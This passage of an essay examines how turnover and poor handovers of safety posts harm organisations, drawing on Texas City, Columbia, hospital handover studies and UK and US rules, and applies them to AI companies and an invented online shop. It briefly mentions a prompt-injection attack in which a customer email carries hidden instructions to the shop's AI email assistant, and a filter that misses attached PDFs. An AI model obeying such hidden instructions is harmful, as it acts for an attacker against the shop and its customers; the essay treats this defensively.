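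Robinson did not blame OpenAI's problems on turnover. If the company took his advice, it would probably hire more newcomers, some into senior posts. The experience of other industries may therefore show both what a company loses when leaders change and what it can gain.

### Nine plant managers at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), describes the technical failure and the years of management decisions before it.

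That morning, operators restarted a processing unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 52-metre tower for more than three hours without letting any out, because one of them had closed the outlet valve. The level indicator showed the liquid falling while it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm failed to go off. Liquid spilled into a pipe at the top of the tower, and the pressure opened the relief valves. For six minutes the liquid poured into a drum with an open chimney, a 1950s design that had no flare to burn off escaping fuel. The liquid overflowed and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling diesel truck probably ignited. All the dead were contractors working in or around temporary trailers, some of which BP had placed only 37 metres from the drum.

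The refinery had changed managers unusually often. A separate inquiry, the Baker Panel, counted nine plant managers since 1997, five of them between 2001 and 2003, or about one every seven months. BP had merged with the refinery's former owner, Amoco, in 1999, made the refinery part of a larger complex in 2001, and dissolved that complex in 2004. BP's policy required managers to assess how such changes might affect safety, but at Texas City they generally did so only in informal discussions.

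A few weeks before the explosion, the refinery's leaders asked a consulting firm, the Telos Group, why safety was so hard to manage there. Telos, which had surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112, replied that it had "never seen an organization with such a history of leadership changes" in so short a time. It also found that safety initiatives lasted no longer than the leaders who started them.

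They also described how short terms can affect a manager's decisions long before the manager leaves. Injuries and budgets counted for or against whoever was in charge that year. The effects of neglected maintenance might appear later, "on someone else's watch", so saving money on it was more acceptable.

An invented example shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose a worn pipe has a 10% chance of bursting in any year. A manager who stays for seven months and doesn't replace it has a

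1 − 0.9^(7/12) ≈ 6%

chance of being in charge when it bursts. Over eight years, however, the refinery has a 1 − 0.9^8 ≈ 57% chance of a burst. Each manager can reasonably expect to get away with the saving, although the refinery as a whole probably won't. A perfect handover would do little about this, because every manager might know about the pipe.

### What BP knew before the explosion

Leaders at the Texas City refinery still knew about the danger. A 2002 study warned them of a possible major accident, and a 2003 audit found the equipment in poor condition. In November 2004, managers showed supervisors photographs of the 23 workers who had died at the site since 1974. A business plan dated eight days before the explosion predicted that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

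In a digest for the disaster's twentieth anniversary, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board quoted the safety expert Trevor Kletz, who wrote that industrial accidents happen "because we do not use available knowledge". The drum is a good example. The US workplace safety agency had called a similar one unsafe in 1992, although it later withdrew the citation. In 2002 BP's engineers proposed connecting the drum to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option.

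Other knowledge was never recorded. The drum and its chimney had been involved in eight earlier incidents, three of which did not appear in any BP database. BP investigated only two as safety incidents. Even a manager who had stayed for ten years might not have known about all eight.

The merger also weakened the people who looked after safety knowledge. BP dismantled Amoco's central group for process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases) and spread its work across the company. Amoco's former refineries kept using its engineering standards, but nobody updated them. The Baker Panel concluded that the new structure had produced "a number of weak process safety voices" that could not influence major decisions. OpenAI's critics feared a similar outcome when it merged its safety and research organisations.

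Pressure to cut costs explains much of what went wrong. Between 1992 and 1999, the refinery's total maintenance spending fell by 41%, and BP pressed for further cuts after the merger. The central training department shrank from 28 people to eight. On the day of the explosion, the operators had probably been working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 consecutive days. BP also judged safety mainly by counting personal injuries, which fell while the equipment got worse. In one bonus scheme, cost categories made up half of the total and safety a tenth, and the scheme's only safety measure for 2003 and 2004 was the injury rate.

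A change in the bonus rules may explain one decline in safety work better than turnover does. In 2002, refinery staff completed 95% of the process safety tasks that came out of audits and investigations. By 2004 the figure was 79%. The refinery's process safety manager said the rate had fallen since 2003, when the company stopped counting these tasks towards bonuses.

Individual leaders still made a difference. In 1999 the head of another BP refinery considered a 25% cost cut unsafe and refused to make it in full, while Texas City came close to the target. In 2002 a new director of the Texas City complex saw that its equipment was "in complete decline" and ordered the study that warned of a major accident. Turnover helped here because the new director questioned conditions that others had tolerated. But the director took direct charge of the refinery in spring 2004, and it exploded less than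 a year later. Recognising the problem was not enough without the money to fix it. When BP's executives asked for another 25% budget cut for 2005, the refinery's head got less than half of it reversed.

### Columbia and the lessons of Challenger

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and damaged the left wing. During the return, superheated air entered the wing and destroyed it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

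NASA had lost another shuttle, Challenger, in 1986, when rubber seals in a booster rocket failed. In both cases engineers had seen the fault on earlier flights. The original design did not allow for foam strikes or eroded seals, but after the first incidents engineers decided that the shuttle could tolerate the damage. Each safe return made the next flight seem safer. In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit one of the booster rockets. NASA gave the problem a lower status than it had given earlier cases, and twice postponed the deadline for dealing with it, the second time until after Columbia's flight.

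Sally Ride, a former astronaut who served on the investigations of both the Challenger and Columbia accidents, spoke of "echoes" of Challenger in the Columbia accident. She could recognise them partly because she had helped investigate Challenger, whereas an employee who joined NASA in 1995 would have had to learn about it from documents and colleagues.

The documents about foam were not much help. Before Challenger, engineers had left increasingly worried records about the seals, but investigators found no such records about foam. NASA often labelled foam damage "in-family", meaning only that it was within the range of what engineers had seen before, but a newcomer could easily have taken the label to mean that the damage was safe.

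NASA also lost experienced people, though mostly below the top. In 1996 it began handing much of the shuttle's operation to a single contractor. Experienced engineers changed jobs, and less experienced ones replaced them and moved into management roles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that this contributed to a decline in NASA's own technical ability. The programme had little spare capacity to make up for the loss. John Logsdon, a professor at George Washington University, told PBS that its budget and workforce each shrank by 40% during the 1990s.

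The damage took time to appear. In November 1996, as the contract was taking effect, NASA's outside safety panel found that the contract had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another team warned that the drive to cut costs was eroding the programme's ability to manage risk. The accident came more than six years after the panel's review. A study of the change after six months would probably have found no effects.

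NASA also undid what it had learned. After Challenger, it made many of the changes that investigators recommended, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that later management decisions had reversed them. NASA also kept treating the shuttle as an operational vehicle when it was still experimental, much as a company might treat a pilot project as an ordinary product. Forgetting can't explain that mistake, because investigators had criticised it after Challenger and outside reviews repeated the criticism in 1990 and 1999.

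Members of the Board told reporters that NASA had largely "forgotten or ignored" the lessons of Challenger, according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*. Better records and longer terms can help an organisation that forgets, but one that ignores what it knows needs somebody with the power to stop a launch. In 2002 a task force had proposed giving an independent safety office one of three "keys" to each launch, so that no shuttle could fly without its agreement. The Board thought this proposal was imperfect but agreed that an independent office should be able to stop a launch.

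The Board wrote that NASA could not solve its problems "simply by retirements, resignations, or transferring personnel" and that culture can survive "the reassignment of key personnel". At AI companies, a strong safety culture may likewise survive the loss of its leader, but a new safety lead may change very little where the culture is weak.

Investigators examined both cases because an accident had happened. A refinery that had nine managers in the same years but no explosion would not have attracted an inquiry. To find out whether changes of leader usually make organisations less safe, researchers also need to study changes that were not followed by an accident.

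### Measuring the effect of a new manager

Health care offers useful evidence because many similar organisations record harm to patients. Castle (2001), in *Administrator Turnover and Quality of Care in Nursing Homes*, examined 420 American homes. Administrators run the homes day to day, so their job is closer to a product lead's than a hospital chief executive's is. Homes that changed administrators more often tended to have above-average shares of residents who had pressure ulcers, had urinary catheters or took psychoactive drugs.

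The study compared homes with one another and did not follow each home before and after a change, so it can't rule out that bad care drove administrators away. An administrator might resign because the owner refuses to hire enough nurses, and the same shortage could cause the pressure ulcers. The administrator's departure would then be a symptom, as Robinson said his own was.

Janke, Propper and Sadun (2019), in *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector*, studied English public hospitals under successive chief executives. The researchers could check whether good or bad results followed executives who had moved from one hospital to another. They found little evidence that the chief executive affected a hospital's performance, including its clinical results.

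This is evidence against the idea that everything depends on the person at the top, but it doesn't show that a change of leader is harmless. Two equally good executives could get the same results over several years even if the months of transition between them were dangerous. A chief executive is also several levels away from the patients, so losing the only person who understands a ward's equipment might do more harm.

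Studies that simply compare results before and after a change can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose a hospital normally has about 10 serious errors a month but has 16 one month, mostly through bad luck. The board dismisses the manager, and the next month there are 10 again. The new manager seems to have improved safety, although the number would probably have fallen anyway.

Illness offers a cleaner test because a company's poor results rarely cause it. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) used hospital stays to study Danish companies. Profitability fell when chief executives were in hospital, but the study found no similar effect for other senior executives. It measured profits, not safety, and a company could lose its safety lead for months without any effect on profits. Its method would still suit AI companies. Researchers could compare launches during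 a safety lead's unplanned illness or parental leave with launches when the lead was at work, though they would need launches from many companies.

### Handovers between hospital doctors

The best evidence that a good handover can prevent harm comes from shorter absences, such as those between shifts. Hospital doctors hand over their patients at the end of every shift, and the next doctor may not hear that a child is allergic to a drug or that a test result is due at midnight. Poor handover also contributed to the Texas City explosion. BP had no rule about what operators had to tell each other when shifts changed, and the operators communicated critical information about the restart poorly.

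I-PASS is a programme that teaches doctors to hand over patients in a fixed order: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and synthesis by the receiver. For situation awareness, the doctor who is leaving explains what might go wrong and what to do about it. For synthesis, the doctor who is taking over repeats the main points and asks questions. Hospitals that adopt the programme train their doctors, watch some of the handovers and give feedback.

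*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) tested a handoff programme in the children's departments of nine North American hospitals. It compared 5,516 admissions before the programme with 5,224 afterwards. The doctors who classified the errors did not know which period each case came from.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
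|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | −23% |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 | −30% |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 | Not statistically significant |

The hospitals avoided about one case of preventable harm for every 70 admissions. Handovers took almost the same time as before, about two and a half minutes per patient.

All nine hospitals adopted the programme, so there was no separate control group, and errors might have fallen for other reasons. The last row of the table makes some of those reasons less likely, because unavoidable harm should also have fallen if the patients in the second period had been healthier. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals.

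Later results are encouraging but less certain. In 2023 Starmer and colleagues reported on 32 hospitals, including departments that treat adults. Harmful events linked to handovers fell by 47%, with major events falling from 1.7 to 0.9 per doctor per year and minor events from 17.5 to 9.3. But the doctors reported these figures themselves, and doctors who have just learned a new method may expect it to work.

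Parent, LaGrone and colleagues (2018) used a stronger design in *Effect of Standardized Handoff Curriculum on Improved Clinician Preparedness in the Intensive Care Unit*. Eight intensive care units adopted a version of I-PASS in random order, so units that had not yet started served as a comparison. Doctors were less likely to say that a handover had left them unprepared, but the researchers found no clear change in patients' time in intensive care or on a ventilator. These outcomes depend on much more than handovers, so the study could easily have missed a small benefit.

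Handing over a leadership post is probably harder than handing over a shift. A ward with two handovers a day has 730 a year, so doctors get plenty of practice and soon find out what they left out. None of the three heads of Preparedness at OpenAI held the post for more than about nine months, and each could hand it over only once. A doctor is also usually back the next day to answer questions, while a safety lead who joins a competitor is not.

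The two handovers also differ in content. A doctor passes on a list of patients whom the next doctor can examine within minutes. The safety lead at the online shop has to pass on the argument for the €50 limit, a promise to the support department and a feeling that certain drafts look suspicious. Her successor can't check a promise that nobody mentions. A missed allergy may cause harm within hours, but forgetting the reason for a safeguard may cause no harm until someone changes the safeguard two years later.

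Even so, one part of I-PASS transfers well. The receiver repeats the main points, so both people can discover a misunderstanding while the person who knows the answer is still there.

### Whether AI is too different

AI products change much faster than refineries. The drum at Texas City had a design that was about 50 years old, so a warning from 1992 was still useful in 2005. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra. A safety lead's detailed knowledge of one model's test results may be out of date before a successor has found the records. If most knowledge goes out of date that quickly, losing someone who knows last year's models matters less, and a newcomer with recent experience elsewhere may be more useful.

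Other knowledge lasts longer. At the shop, the exact wording of the May attack might not work on a new model, but the lesson that a customer's email can contain hidden instructions still applies. A promise to the support department still holds after the shop changes its model, and it still helps to know which managers tend to shorten tests before a launch. It is hard for a departing lead to separate these lasting lessons from hundreds of details that nobody will need again.

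When a safety post at an AI company is empty for ten months, the company loses the former lead's knowledge and also has nobody whose main job is to learn what the newest models can do. The second problem is smaller at a refinery without a process safety manager, because its pipes will be the same after ten months, while an AI company may have several new models by then.

AI's hazards are also less well documented. A new manager at Texas City could read industry guidelines, government rules and reports on explosions elsewhere, though these were not enough to prevent the accident. A new safety lead at an AI company has far less to read. Robinson called the industry's tests of whether models share human values "coarse". Where published tests are crude, a company depends more on people who have watched many models misbehave and can tell when a good score is misleading. Losing them should therefore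 do more harm than losing someone whose knowledge is written down.

Institutional knowledge can also be wrong. NASA's engineers had seen foam hit the shuttle for years and became convinced it was harmless. A safety lead who has seen ten models pass the same test may likewise trust the test too much. A newcomer from aviation might ask what the test could have missed, although she would still need colleagues who know how the models behave.

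The comparison works best for how people behave in organisations. Managers at AI companies can also put off costs until someone else has the job, or mistake a run of luck for proof of safety, because these problems don't depend on the technology. The figures are harder to apply, because nobody knows whether a structured handover would prevent 30% of the avoidable harm from AI products, or whether frequent changes of safety lead do as much damage as frequent changes of nursing-home administrator.

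## How to hand over a safety or product post

In a handover, the person leaving a post passes their duties, knowledge and open questions to their successor. No AI company appears to have published a procedure for handing over its safety lead's post. British banks, British nuclear sites and American airlines must follow rules about changes in comparable posts, and much of what those rules require would suit even a small company.

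### Thirty days at the online shop

Suppose the online shop's safety lead resigns on 1 June and will leave on 30 June. The owners have no successor yet, so they first have to decide who will be able to stop a release on 1 July. They choose the shop's senior tester as interim head and put his authority in writing:

- He holds the post from 1 July to 30 September. If there is still no permanent head by then, the owners must renew his appointment, or nobody can approve a release.
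- He can delay or refuse any release, including one that the departing lead has already approved.
- Only the owners can overrule him, and they must give their reasons in writing.
- He can read all test results, logs and complaints, and can spend up to €10,000 on tests without asking the product lead.
- A named engineer replaces him when he is ill or on holiday.

Without this note, a product lead who wants to release something could argue that an interim head only gives advice. Even with the note, an interim head who wants the permanent job may avoid annoying the people who will choose who gets it, so the owners should keep the product lead out of that decision.

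In her first week of notice, the departing lead lists everything that is still open:

| What she passes on | Her entry | What the interim head does next |
|---|---|---|
| Pending launch | New version of the email assistant, due on 10 July; nobody has tested refunds in Polish | Runs the test before signing |
| Power to stop a release | The safety lead signs the release form | Checks that the release software accepts his signature and no longer accepts hers |
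| Exception and its end date | Refunds of up to €80 for late furniture, without a supervisor, until 31 July | Ends the exception or justifies a new date |
| Promise | Support agents keep checking drafts until after a second trial | Asks the product lead to reserve two engineers for four weeks |
| Unresolved warning | The filter for hidden text doesn't check attached PDFs | Repeats the May attack with a PDF |
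| Stage of each deployment | Email assistant in production; fraud tool in a pilot until 31 July, for clothes only | Compares the deployment register with the logs |

Each entry also needs a reason and the name of someone who can explain it. The furniture exception may exist because late deliveries overwhelmed the supervisors in May. If they have caught up by July, the interim head can let the exception end.

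She should also write down which problems worry her most, because a list of 30 open points doesn't show that the PDF gap could do far more damage than the other 29. If an opinion is awkward to put on paper, for instance that the product lead shortens tests whenever a release is late, she can pass it on in conversation. *The impact on onboarding and exit procedures of Senior Managers*, by the law firm Walker Morris, recommends a meeting as well as a document for this kind of handover in finance.

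The handover also needs to cover her AI tools. If she has spent a year correcting an assistant that helps her review drafts, its saved instructions and examples contain some of her judgement, and the shop could lose them when it closes her account. Ekelhart and colleagues point out that a company can often remove client names from written instructions and keep the method, whereas an assistant's memory may mix the two so thoroughly that removing the names destroys the method. They propose an exit procedure that the system can carry out, which requires recording who contributed what from the beginning. They also ask whether a company may keep consulting a recognisable simulation of someone who has left. In safety work, such a simulation might also give a confident answer about a risk that the real person had never considered.

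In the second and third weeks, the interim head and the departing lead work side by side. He reviews the July release while she watches and asks why he approved a particular draft. They visit the head of support and the filter's engineer so both colleagues know whom to call in July. She might also agree to answer questions for a few paid hours after she leaves, but a new employer may not allow this.

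If the permanent head arrives in September, she will never meet the former lead who set the rules, and the interim head will have to do a second handover. If each handover passes on 90% of what matters, two in a row pass on 81%. The owners can reduce the loss by recruiting quickly or by inviting the former lead back for a day.

A product lead's handover follows the same steps but covers different items. It should include the staff and computing power reserved for each item on the roadmap, promises made to other departments, and ideas the team has already rejected. If the rejected ideas are left out, a successor may spend a month relearning why, for example, automatic refunds were a bad idea.

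### Testing whether the successor understands

Handing over a document doesn't show that the new team understands it. In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) propose a "tested handover", in which the new team must find and combine the relevant expertise, explain the limits of what they have learned, apply that knowledge, and identify open questions. The organisation notes any gaps, has them explained and updates its records before it relies on the new team.

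At the shop, the test could take place on 22 June, which leaves a week to correct mistakes. The departing lead describes several situations, and the interim head may use the documents but can't ask her for help:

- A new model scores 98% on the release test, one point below the pass mark, and the product lead wants an exception.
- A customer sends an invoice as a PDF, and the filter lets it through.
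- A warehouse manager asks to use the fraud tool for headphones.
- The head of support wants to know when the second trial will start.

For each case, the successor explains what he would decide, why, and whom he would ask. If he considers the invoice safe because the filter is switched on, he has misunderstood the filter, and his predecessor can correct him before she leaves.

A short test can easily miss a mistake. Suppose the handover covers 30 points and he has misunderstood six of them. If she picks n points at random, the chance of finding at least one misunderstanding is

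1 − C(24, n) / C(30, n),

where C counts the ways of choosing n points. This gives about 70% for five points and 93% for ten. She shouldn't choose entirely at random, however, because misunderstanding the PDF gap is worse than forgetting where the old reports are.

Zhu and colleagues have not tried their method in a real organisation, and they warn that someone can repeat an explanation correctly without fully understanding it. The commercial products they found pass on a conversation or a summary when an AI agent hands a customer to a human colleague, but the product documents don't describe any test of what the colleague has understood. Zhu and colleagues also separate the test from the decision to transfer responsibility. If the interim head does badly on the test, the owners might postpone the July release or ask the engineer to decide about attachments for a month, either of which would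 be better than leaving the post empty.

### The same departure without notice

Now suppose the safety lead falls seriously ill on 1 June and can't answer questions. The shop has no time for a list, an overlap or a test, so it depends on what it prepared earlier.

Some British financial firms prepare for this with a "living will", a document that senior managers update regularly in case they leave suddenly. It is the most common approach, according to TISA's *SMCR Handover Procedures, Living Will* (2019), guidance from a financial industry association. The shop would need the following in place by 31 May:

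- a living will with the same six kinds of entry as the table, no more than a month old
- a deputy whose written authority begins automatically when the lead is absent
- release software that refuses to publish a new version without a valid signature
- a second person with access to the test data, logs and suppliers' accounts
- a deployment register that alerts the deputy to end dates
- the reason for each safeguard, stored beside the safeguard.

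On the first morning, the deputy takes over and postpones a release due on 3 June because she doesn't know whether the tests were complete. The living will dates from 11 May, so she reads the release forms signed since then and finds the furniture exception. She then asks the heads of support, sales and the warehouses what the safety lead promised them. Only the head of support remembers the promise about the second trial, which would have been lost if she hadn't asked.

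Some of the lead's knowledge is gone, including her ability to sense when a polite draft is about to promise something false. The deputy can be more cautious until someone else acquires that knowledge. For example, two testers might read 100 drafts a day together for a month, and the shop might lower the refund limit from €50 to €30 during that time.

Handovers are harder when someone is dismissed than when they fall ill, because managers may keep the plan secret until the last day and the person may not want to help afterwards. If people routinely update their handover notes every month, a recent version will exist without managers having to reveal the plan, and the person will have written it before knowing about the dismissal.

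### Handover and temporary cover in British finance

The UK Financial Conduct Authority's rule *Handover procedures and material* comes close to requiring this whole procedure. It applies to banks, many insurers and other firms that are larger or more complex, and it covers "SMF managers", the people in senior posts that need the regulator's approval. When someone becomes an SMF manager, or an existing one's job or responsibilities change, the firm must take all reasonable steps to give that person, and whoever supervises them, the information they could reasonably expect to need from the first day.

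The firm must have a written handover policy and keep records of the steps it took. Under the FCA's non-binding guidance, the handover material should cover unresolved or possible breaches and any concerns regulators have raised. It should be "practical and helpful and not just a record", set priorities, and include judgement and opinion. The predecessor should contribute, perhaps through a handover certificate, although the FCA accepts that a certificate will sometimes be impractical. Firms don't have to send the material to the regulator, so the new manager is likely to be the first person to notice if it is poor.

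A separate rule allows temporary cover for a post when the absence is short or reasonably unforeseen. Under the old version, an unapproved stand-in could serve for 12 weeks, and the firm had to find a permanent replacement and get them approved in that time. Around 40% of respondents to a 2023 consultation thought the rule did not help enough, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Times up reforming the 12 week rule under SMCR*.

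Since 24 April 2026, firms have had 12 weeks to submit the application, and the stand-in can stay until the regulator decides. In an example from the FCA's *The 12-week rule* (2026), a firm applies after five weeks, withdraws the application two weeks later, and applies for somebody else two weeks after that. Approval takes eight more weeks, so the stand-in serves for 17 weeks. If the second application had come after week 12, the firm could not have used the extension.

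The stand-in must be fit for the role but does not take over all of the absent manager's duties. Certain responsibilities that the regulator prescribes must go to another approved senior manager, unless the stand-in is already one. Firms can't use the rule to avoid planning for foreseeable absences. If a manager agrees a retirement date a year ahead, for example, the firm must have a successor approved in time. Firms don't routinely have to report that they are using the rule, though they may have to report the manager's absence.

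Some firms asked for six months instead of 12 weeks because recruiting a senior manager takes so long. The FCA refused in its *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026), arguing that 12 weeks should be enough for firms with good succession plans, and that firms needing longer can apply for approval of an interim manager. It expected to consult on a second set of changes later in 2026.

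The legal deadline for a decision is currently three months, so a stand-in whose firm applies in the last week will usually have served for about 25 weeks at most. OpenAI had no head of Preparedness for at least 43 weeks. A rule like this one would have allowed it a qualified interim head, but the company would have had to name that person and ask for approval.

### Organisational change at British nuclear sites

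The rule for nuclear sites deals more with changes to the organisation than with individuals. It is Condition 36 of every site licence, and *LC 36*, a guide for inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), quotes it in full. The licence holder must have enough money and staff to operate safely. It must also control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety, which includes classifying the change by its importance and documenting why it is safe. ONR can order the licence holder to halt a change, which can then continue only with ONR's consent.

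Companies compare each proposed change, including changes on the board, with a "nuclear baseline", a description of all the posts and skills they need to manage nuclear safety. They record proposals in a change register. Inspectors check some of them to see whether the company understood the risks, watched what happened and reviewed the result.

According to ONR's *Organisational change* (2024), a company need not start this process when it replaces one person with an equally qualified successor. A different licence condition covers individual qualifications. The process does apply when several changes affect the same area or when responsibilities move, partly to stop companies from splitting a large change into small ones that look harmless. Long vacancies can also require an assessment. A temporary arrangement needs a fixed duration and a plan for ending it, either by returning to the old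 structure or making the new one official.

OpenAI's changes in July 2026 are the kind this rule is meant to cover. Within about a month, the head of safety systems left, the company merged safety with research, and several leads took over the work of Preparedness. Each step had its own explanation, but before making such changes, a nuclear operator would have had to assess their combined effect and name the signs that the new structure was failing.

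The quality of the assessment still matters, as BP's informal discussions at Texas City showed, so it helps that ONR can inspect the register and talk to staff at every level.

### Reporting a vacancy at an American airline

US airlines must have full-time managers in five roles: director of safety, director of operations, chief pilot for each category of aircraft, director of maintenance and chief inspector. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can approve a different set of posts if the airline shows it can operate just as safely. The airline's manual must list each manager's name, duties and authority. The airline must also tell its local FAA office within 10 days if one of these managers is replaced or a post becomes vacant, according to *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter* in the eCFR, a continuously updated online version of the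 federal rules.

The regulation does not limit how long a post may stay empty. FAA's *Management Vacancies Under Sections 119.65 and 119.69* (2012), a temporary notice that expired in 2013, advised inspectors that a vacancy should last only as long as the airline reasonably needed, usually 10 to 60 days at the time. The airline was supposed to explain how it was filling the post. If it appointed an employee, it could send a résumé to show that the person was qualified.

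This rule doesn't cover handover. An airline could comply by reporting a well-qualified new director of safety on time, even if the old director left without briefing the new one. But the notice takes little effort to write, and it prevents a vacancy from going unnoticed. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela gave up the Preparedness post about three weeks before announcing it. Under this rule, an airline in the same position would have had to tell its regulator before the public heard.

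### What AI developers have to do

The main laws on advanced AI apply only to companies that develop the models. New York's law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that builds an application on someone else's model, as the online shop does, is not a "frontier developer" under that law, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

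California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries out its procedures. The company must review the framework every year and publish any "material modification" with a justification within 30 days, but the law does not define that term, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). A company that merges its safety and research teams might have to publish an explanation if the merger changes practices described in the framework. It probably would not have to publish one if its head of safety left and the text stayed the same.

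SB 53 can still make a company's own promise about a post binding. In the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to keep a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves training and release decisions under the policy and reports violations to the board. If a company makes such a promise in its published framework, leaving the post empty could break the law. OpenAI's framework has a committee with a rotating chair but no promise to keep a head of Preparedness, so OpenAI runs less risk of breaking the law this way. The law may therefore discourage companies from making specific promises.

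New York's governor signed an amendment to the RAISE Act in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Large developers will have to file a statement with the state's financial regulator. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* lists its contents as the company's identity, contact details and, for some companies, ownership, none of which shows who can stop a launch.

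The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most detailed requirements on responsibility. For models that pose systemic risks, a company that signs the code must assign at least one senior executive to monitor risk management, and that executive must not also run research or product development. OpenAI signed the code. After the merger in July 2026, Mia Glaese was vice president of both research and safety, so it seems someone else would have to do the monitoring. OpenAI may well have such a person, but the code does not require it to publish the name.

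The newest commitments are voluntary and come from the White House. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later and could still require a named head and a handover. An auditor could also ask who held the safety post on the date of each launch, which would reveal a vacancy even if nobody had to report it.

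| Rule | Responsible person | Notice of a vacancy | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK finance | Approved senior managers | May have to report an absence | Required |
| UK nuclear | Safety posts listed in the baseline | No fixed deadline | Safety assessment of larger changes |
| US airlines | Five named managers | Within 10 days | Not mentioned |
| California SB 53 | No named officer | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
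| New York RAISE Act | Company contact only | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| EU code of practice | Executives with defined roles | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Committee and chief executive | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic's 2025 policy | Responsible Scaling Officer | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| White House commitments | Safety team and outside auditor | None announced | None announced |

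A regulator could require notice of a vacancy by copying one sentence from aviation rules. A duty to hand over is harder to enforce, because officials can check whether a notice met its deadline more easily than whether a successor understands a test. The British approach avoids this difficulty by making the firm responsible for the handover material and giving the successor a right to expect it.

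### What people may say after they leave

Exit agreements can restrict what the company and the public learn from people who leave. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he believed this would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

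OpenAI reversed the policy within days. It told former employees it would not cancel their shares, and released them from the promise unless it was mutual. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to the shares, but Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI such powers and bore his signature. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had also required staff to get the company's permission before giving information to federal regulators. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make such disclosures.

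Ordinary confidentiality still applies after the reversal. A former safety lead can write that launches were too rushed, as David Robinson did, but usually can't publish the test results that would prove it. There are good reasons for confidentiality, since details of how to get past a safeguard could help an attacker. The team should record a leaver's warnings before anyone discusses the exit agreement, because someone worried about losing shares may list very few of them.

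SB 53 also extends whistleblower protections, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. Developers may not use contracts or company policies to stop covered employees from telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and they may not retaliate against employees who do. Large developers must have an anonymous reporting channel and tell their directors about its reports at least once a quarter, so directors have a source of warnings even when the safety post is empty.

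The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a safety lead qualifies but a product lead may not. It does not cover talking to a journalist, and it does not clearly cover people who have left. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, does protect people who report what they learned in a former job.

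### What formal handovers cost

A careful handover takes time from people who are already busy. At the shop, the departing lead might spend 40 hours on it, the interim head 60, and five colleagues two hours each, for a total of 110 hours. That is reasonable once every three years. At a company where the safety lead changes every eight months, a month of handing over and another of learning the job would leave only six months of ordinary work. Reducing turnover may then help more than improving the handover.

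Formal authority can also delay urgent repairs. If the shop's software blocks every release without a signature, nobody can release a fix to the filter while the interim head is on a plane. The owners could keep the signature rule for new features, which can wait, but let the engineer on call switch off a feature or restore an earlier version without one, since both are usually safer than waiting.

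According to the FCA, British firms complained that the forms for approving senior managers were too long and required supporting documents of little value. The regulator promised to require fewer. It was already deciding 94.7% of applications within two months, so preparing an application may have burdened firms more than waiting for the decision. A handover file can grow in the same way. If each manager adds a page after something goes wrong and nobody removes one, the fifth successor might sign 80 pages without reading them. The test with invented situations partly prevents this, because the departing lead can delete any page that nobody would need to answer a realistic question.

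A deadline for filling a post may lead a company to appoint whoever is available. OpenAI took more than ten months to fill the Preparedness post, and few people can judge whether a model is dangerous. With a 12-week deadline, it might have chosen a manager who approved whatever the product teams sent. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, tells its inspectors to confirm that people can do their jobs to the required standard, because "the mere occupation of posts is not sufficient". An AI company's auditor could similarly ask when the safety lead last delayed a release and what happened next. The auditor would also need to see the test results, because a lead who has never delayed a release may have had only safe products to review.
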